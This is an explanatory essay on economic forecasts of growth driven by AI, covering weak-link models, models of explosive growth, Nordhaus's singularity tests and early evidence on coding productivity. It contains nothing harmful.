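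The growth forecast is also sensitive to the estimated automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for Φ divides the automation rate by 1−σ, adds people's rate of improvement, and divides the sum by the growth rate of total output. Their figures give (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. Halving the automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth from 19% to 1.3% a year. An error of that size in the other direction would make growth explode even if past trends continue.

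The historical result also depends on σ, though less strongly. In the March draft, freezing automation would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth at σ = 0.1, 87% at 0.3 and 134% at 0.5. A figure above 100% means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026, when their forecast for 2060 was 19% above trend. They had moved to 0.3 by March and 0.2 by the summer. At 0.2, the share of growth lost would be between 57% and 87%.

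Even without these numbers, it is plausible that much of past growth came from giving machines more tasks, because they do far more kinds of work than in 1950. The 87% figure, and any forecast that depends on it, deserves much less trust until someone measures automation another way. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error.

### Critics who expect faster growth

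Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of the past but doubts that it says much about AI. He was writing about the January draft, which had output 4% above trend by 2040, and he made five objections:

- Ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks alike, whereas companies would aim research at the bottlenecks.
- AI that improves AI is not a separate process.
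- The settings come from decades of data, and AI may change them, for example by making research itself more efficient.
- "Digital workers" could multiply much faster than people.
- Machines never help people do a task better. They only replace them.

The point about digital workers is weaker than it seems. In the model, a program that does a person's task is capital that has become good at that task, and firms can already buy as much capital as they can afford. Calling the program a worker makes no difference unless it can do more tasks, or improves faster, than earlier machines did. The disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation, which the forecast based on the computer industry partly covers. That forecast is not in the January slides but is in the draft of 29 March, which came about two weeks after Coey's essay.

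His point about research is harder to answer. If a shortage of nurses makes nursing expensive, inventors have more reason to work on machines that can nurse. In the model, firms can automate expensive tasks first, but researchers can't concentrate on them. Nursing has long been expensive, though, and that incentive alone hasn't produced a robot nurse, so it's unclear how much directed research would shorten the delay.

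The last objection is also strong. An AI that coaches a novice electrician through a difficult job helps a person do better at a task that machines can't yet take over. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI raised that rate to 1%, their shortcut would give a Φ of about 1.1, enough for growth to explode eventually.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disputes the inputs to Jones's model but not its structure. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks the model would produce similar growth with his assumptions. He notes that the data behind the automation rate end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI that can learn almost any task. He also expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030.

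Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will beat people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on.

His evidence is mostly about cognitive work, especially the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and he assumes the trend extends to physical work. He may be right, since robots can now learn in similar ways. But robots have to be built, powered and maintained, and better software doesn't quickly produce a hundred million of them.

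He also says that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, but that holds only if the new weak links can expand quickly. He expects them to include energy. If power stations take years to build and σ is low, a shortage of energy would hold back growth just as a shortage of electricians would.

In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can also become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to the literature review *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is at least twice the present rate and well above what Jones and Tonetti forecast if past trends continue.

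### Smaller forecasts for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years (梁, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%.

Over a year or two, the same arithmetic of shares works for any input that gets cheaper, and it doesn't depend on σ. Acemoglu's forecast is small because he expected AI to take on few tasks and save modestly on each. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are small for a different reason, because they are small even though AI is allowed to be perfect at a large part of the economy's work.

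Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated an effect of about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over ten years, which is ten times his total. Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2040 if past patterns continue is 4% above trend after 20 years, or about 0.2 points a year, which is between the other two estimates.

Both ten-year estimates date from 2024, when AI mostly answered questions and drafted text. Coey notes that in software engineering it now works more like a digital colleague, so Acemoglu's share of tasks is probably too low. Raising the share to 20% and the saving to 30% would give 6% over the decade.

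Productivity data don't yet favour the higher estimates. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far, and attributed the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. All of these forecasts would predict a small effect at that level of use, so the data will be a better test of them when firms give AI a large share of their tasks.

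## Whether the computing record counts against forecasts of rapid growth from AI

Some economists think AI could make the world economy grow 30% a year or more, about ten times as fast as it does now. Their models resemble the weak-link models, except that machines eventually take over nearly all of the essential tasks. Computers never came close to doing that, so their modest effect on growth is weaker evidence against these forecasts than it looks, though it does test some of the forecasts' assumptions.

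### How the models produce rapid growth

The forecasts rest on four assumptions:

- Machines can do nearly every task that people do.
- Firms can copy or build these machines, as they do other capital.
- Owners reinvest much of the output in more machines.
- Machines also do research, which makes later machines better.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000, adds $60,000 a year to output and wears out at 10% a year. If its owners reinvest half of that output, each machine pays for 0.3 new ones a year. After wear, the stock of machines and their output grow 20% a year. If research then halves the price of a machine, growth rises to 50%. But if the machines need human operators, each new one adds less output as operators run out, and growth slows.

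In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that a similar loop drove growth for most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. From about 1880, though, families in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output no longer led to more people, and income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since. AI workers would restart the loop, because firms could use output to make more of them.

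Ideas would make growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady 20%. A second factory needs its own machines but can use the same designs as the first, so doubling an economy's factories, workers and stock of ideas more than doubles its output. New ideas get harder to find, but in Davidson's models, with realistic settings, AI workers multiply fast enough to make up for it.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu weighed 12 arguments for and against expecting rapid growth from AI. They gave it even odds of happening this century but stressed their uncertainty, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

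The research group Epoch AI built a simulator, *GATE* (2025), that also accounts for the cost of developing AI. In the model, spending on computation produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computation and research. Expanding quickly costs extra, so investors can't build everything at once.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) focus on research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one field speeds up progress in others, and higher output pays for more research.

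| Model | What the result depends on most | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Whether machines can easily replace labour, and how fast automation spreads | About a 30% chance that the world economy grows more than 30% a year by 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Whether AI can replace human labour across the economy | Even odds of growth roughly ten times as fast by 2100 |
| *GATE* | Settings that the user chooses | A range of scenarios instead of one forecast |
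| Davidson and colleagues | Whether the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas | Growth that accelerates without limit within six years, if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors |

Davidson's 30% comes from an appendix. In the main text, he says only that the chance is above 10%, because he puts the chance of developing advanced enough AI this century above 30% and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one in three. The six-year figure instead describes what would follow once software research needed no people, and isn't a forecast of when that will happen.

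Economists also disagree about which kind of automation matters most. Trammell and Korinek find that, in a wide range of models, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. In the six-year simulation, which Korinek also worked on, automating software research is enough when combined with a little automation elsewhere.

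### Which assumptions computers tested

Computers could do only some of the economy's tasks. An office computer of 1990 could add columns, store records and print letters, but it couldn't nurse a patient or lay bricks. As the same tasks got cheaper, each further fall in price saved less, which helps explain why computing's share of income has fallen since 2000. This is strong evidence against any forecast of rapid growth that relies on making a fixed set of tasks ever cheaper. If AI could only answer questions and draft text, for example, a thousandfold fall in its price would not transform the economy.

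Davidson thinks that bottlenecks, like the house inspections in the insurer example, are why a century of automation did not speed up growth.

However, computers kept taking on new tasks, from payrolls to airline bookings to video calls, and economic growth still didn't accelerate. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the fall in arithmetic's value as it got cheaper, because it suggests that adding tasks isn't enough to speed up growth either.

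One reply is that computers took over tasks slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 40 years. At ten times the rate, it would take less than four. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth rises only if machines take over tasks faster than before, and stays higher only if the faster pace continues. The computing record contains no period of very fast automation, so it is weak evidence about how one would affect growth.

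Firms can copy software for almost nothing, and the stock of computer hardware in American businesses grew 31% a year from 1974 to 1990. This fast accumulation did not speed up growth on its own, because computers need people to use them. A clerk with two laptops does little more than a clerk with one. The forecasts of rapid growth from AI assume that AI can also do the clerk's work, so that adding computers in effect adds workers.

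Cheap computing also hasn't led to machines that make machines without people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, an online tracker last updated in July 2026, estimates the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier. If machines could reproduce themselves with no human labour, that share would be 100%. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling. Building AI chips therefore still depends on human work about as much as making electronics did before the AI boom.

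The reinvestment loop existed for computers too, but its effect was tiny. Suppose output rises 1% and firms respond by buying 1% more computers. If computing earns 3% of income, those computers raise output by only about 0.03%, so each round of the loop adds about 3% as much output as the last. Capital as a whole earns roughly 40% of income, so each round of reinvestment in all capital adds about 40% as much as the last, and the gains still shrink toward zero. If machines could do all the work, capital would earn all the income and each round would add as much as the one before. New ideas would then make each round larger than the last.

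When computers' share of income is low, the feedback loop is too weak to speed up growth, whether or not a stronger one would. Both sides would therefore have predicted a small effect from computers, so the computing record doesn't favor either view on this point.

Computers have also done part of the work of research for decades, starting with calculations that people used to do by hand, but growth did not speed up. Chips are the most direct test, because engineers use computers to design better computers. The yearly fall in processor prices slowed from 36% in 2000–2005 to 3% in 2015–2022. Research that still needs people can run into diminishing returns, even in the industry that benefits most from this feedback loop.

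The forecasts assume a loop without that limit. Forethought, a research group, estimates the odds that AI progress would keep accelerating once AI research is automated. It puts them at about 50% if AI improves only its own software, 65% if it improves chip technology and 80% if it expands chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they concern progress in AI, not growth in the economy. The order is still informative, because Forethought is least confident about the software loop, which needs the least new machinery and could therefore start soonest.

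### What people said about computers in 1965

People made similar claims about computers. Nordhaus (2017) recounts in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that Herbert Simon, a leading economist and computer science pioneer, predicted in 1965 that computers would "be able to do anything a man can do" within his own time. When Simon died in 2001, computers still couldn't drive a car or hold a conversation. Anyone who now says that AI is different because it is general has to explain why this claim deserves more trust than the earlier ones did.

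Simon's forecast for the economy turned out much better. He expected computers to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks the two forecasts contradict each other, because machines that could do anything a person can do probably would greatly accelerate productivity growth. If Nordhaus is right, growth stayed ordinary because computers did not become general as soon as Simon expected. Simon's mistake about timing is a good reason to distrust confident dates for general AI, but it gives little reason to think that general AI would have a small effect once it existed.

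Nordhaus uses airline pilots to show why the last step to full automation matters. Going from two pilots per plane to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none means output no longer depends on pilots. Computers mostly made the first kind of change, reducing the labor a task needed without eliminating it.

People may also keep finding new work. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that AI good enough to automate the work of automation could learn new tasks faster than people invent them, though he calls this highly speculative. The computing era fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, since it created jobs such as programming while removing others. But it doesn't show what would happen if machines could learn the new tasks too.

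The best historical argument for rapid growth uses evidence from long before computers. If more people produce more ideas, places with larger populations should have advanced faster. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with each other after about 10,000 BCE, including Eurasia, the Americas and Tasmania. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their original populations, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. But Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals for farming, as Davidson notes, and data on ancient economies are very uncertain.

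One model based on this history, by David Roodman, is fitted to 12,000 years of data and gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of growth above 30%. But such models imply that the world economy should already be growing about 7% a year, roughly twice its actual rate. Davidson attributes the gap to their assumption that more output still leads to more people. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast depends on AI making up for the missing people, so it isn't separate evidence that AI will do so.

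Economists who make long-run forecasts are much more cautious. In a survey that Davidson describes, they expected world income per person to grow 2.1% a year on average until 2100. None of the survey's questions mentioned AI, and the economists rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether the US economy showed signs that information technology was about to make growth surge. In his model, this can happen only if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, so that the elasticity of substitution is above one. The table shows the effect of the elasticity when capital starts with a third of income, then improves and accumulates until there is effectively a thousand times as much of it per worker.

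| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income afterwards | Extra output from 10% more capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | about 0.8% |
| 1 | 33% | about 3.3% |
| 1.25 | 67% | about 6.7% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, capital matters less as it becomes abundant, as happened with computing. If it is above one, output depends more and more on machines, which produce more machines, and growth accelerates. But when Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves 10% a year, growth took off only after about 70 years.

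More recent work suggests that rapid growth may not require a high elasticity. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data that help machines take over more work. Each additional piece of data is worth less than the last, but data don't wear out, and together with investment in capital they are enough to produce runaway growth. This weakens any attempt to rule out rapid growth by measuring the elasticity alone.

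Nordhaus derived six tests from his model. He counted 20% growth a year as a singularity and, for the tests that gave a positive result, estimated when growth would reach that rate if past trends continued. The results below come from the 2017 version of his paper, which uses the same six tests. The last column gives each test's result in the Stanford tracker in July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's verdict |
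|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, 20% growth around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software a rising share of all capital | Yes, 20% growth more than 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
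| Rapid productivity growth that the statistics miss | No | Not tracked |

The dates assume that past trends continue, and AI forecasters expect those trends to change. Capital's share of income was rising about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. Growth passes 20% at about that level in Nordhaus's simulation. The calculation shows that the computer age was not heading for rapid growth any time soon, but it can't show whether a new technology will change the trend. Davidson drew a similar conclusion in 2021. The tests lowered his estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100.

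One of Nordhaus's negative results may not be evidence against a coming singularity. He expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached, but found that it had grown more slowly since 1960. The Stanford researchers dropped this test because rapid growth could raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. The ratio could fall because machines that no longer have to wait for human workers should each produce more.

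Stanford added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. In July 2026, two showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Even the two strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, mostly reflect old trends. The researchers rate each indicator by comparing it with what they would expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level, so a series that has risen steadily since the 1990s counts as strong evidence even if AI has had no effect on it. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity are the most direct measures of rapid growth, and they are still rated neutral.

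Interest rates are a more interesting sign, because lenders who expect to be much richer should demand higher rates. An earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker classed inflation-adjusted rates as neutral, and the July update counts them as mild evidence. But heavy borrowing for data centres would also raise rates, even if the data centres never pay off.

### What AI has done to output so far

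Software is the best place to look for early effects of AI, because programmers adopted it sooner and more thoroughly than most workers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

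| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

AI's gains in software shrink at every stage from writing code to releasing it. AI led developers to write 17 times as much code, but people still had to review it, fix it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, lower than most growth models assume. Under the weak-link formula with that elasticity, perfectly automating half the work would raise output by only 26%.

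The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, sharply in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

These results look like a small version of the computing record, with a large gain in one task and a small one in the final product. But the bottleneck has been moving as AI tools have taken on more tasks over about four years. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The first tools only helped people write code, whereas the agents also took on later steps, such as preparing changes for review.

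The study relies mainly on public projects and leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where cheaper code might matter more. People may also adopt AI tools just as they start a busy project. To check whether this timing explains the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for coding tools that don't use AI. Experiments that assigned autocomplete to developers provide another check on their estimates for that tool.

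Other measurements of AI's effect on programmers vary widely. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024 and that only experienced programmers benefited, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19%, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. Most of these studies tested older tools, so they probably understate what current tools can do.

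Similarly, the number of new books has grown faster than the time people have to read them. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

The evidence is thinner for whole industries. Fortune (2026) reports that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics sees a large AI effect in information and communications technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment fell. That is consistent with AI replacing workers. But the industry was also benefiting from the rush to build data centres, and its measured productivity has grown quickly for decades, so output could have risen while employment fell even if AI contributed little.

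If AI were making software much cheaper to produce, software prices should be falling, but the small consumer price category for software and accessories rose 21% in the year to July 2026. This category is a poor guide to what firms pay, but it shows that cheaper coding has not yet lowered prices for households. That is to be expected, since software releases grew 30% while the amount of code grew much more.

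The coding results are also the best guide here to how much AI speeds up research. Researchers who develop AI write a lot of code, but they also choose what to try, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. If those steps are as hard to replace as reviewing code is, a lab whose engineers produce 17 times as much code would progress only modestly faster. The six-year forecast avoids this problem by assuming that AI does all the software research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. So far, automation has spread quickly from writing code to releasing software, but the spread is far from complete.

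The remaining gains could arrive later, as in the J-curve, once firms change how they review and test software. Computers also took years to raise productivity, and those gains faded within a decade. That history is consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

### Why rapid growth need not bring deflation

If AI made the economy grow 30% a year, prices would not have to fall, because people could gain through higher incomes instead, as they can when growth is slower. Nordhaus (2015), in an early draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses an argument from Simon to show that if prices stay fixed, a cheaper way of producing things raises wages, returns on capital or both.

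Whether prices fall depends on how fast total spending grows relative to output. If output grows 30% a year and spending grows only 5%, prices fall about 19% a year. If the central bank lets spending grow 32.6%, prices rise 2%, its usual target. That would be an extraordinary increase in spending, but most of it would reflect households and firms buying more goods and services.

Rapid growth could even make deflation easier to prevent. Interest rates would be far above zero, so central banks would have plenty of room to cut them, unlike the Bank of Japan, whose rates got stuck near zero. In the simple formula for the neutral interest rate, growth of 30% a year in consumption per person implies an inflation-adjusted rate of about 31%.

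Deflation could still happen. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages might rise or fall if machines did all the work. If wages fell, households that live on them would spend less, and prices would drop unless owners of capital spent or invested enough to make up for it. A central bank could also underestimate how fast output was growing and keep interest rates too high for years, in which case its mistakes would be as much a cause of deflation as the technology.

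For these reasons, the absence of deflation is weak evidence against rapid growth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will bring rapid growth, and that prices would fall in 10% of cases with rapid growth and 2% of cases without it. If prices then keep rising, that person should lower their estimate to about 19%.

Rapid growth might even raise inflation in its early years, as the rush to build data centres may be doing in 2026. But prices in 2026 would also be consistent with an investment boom that never pays off.
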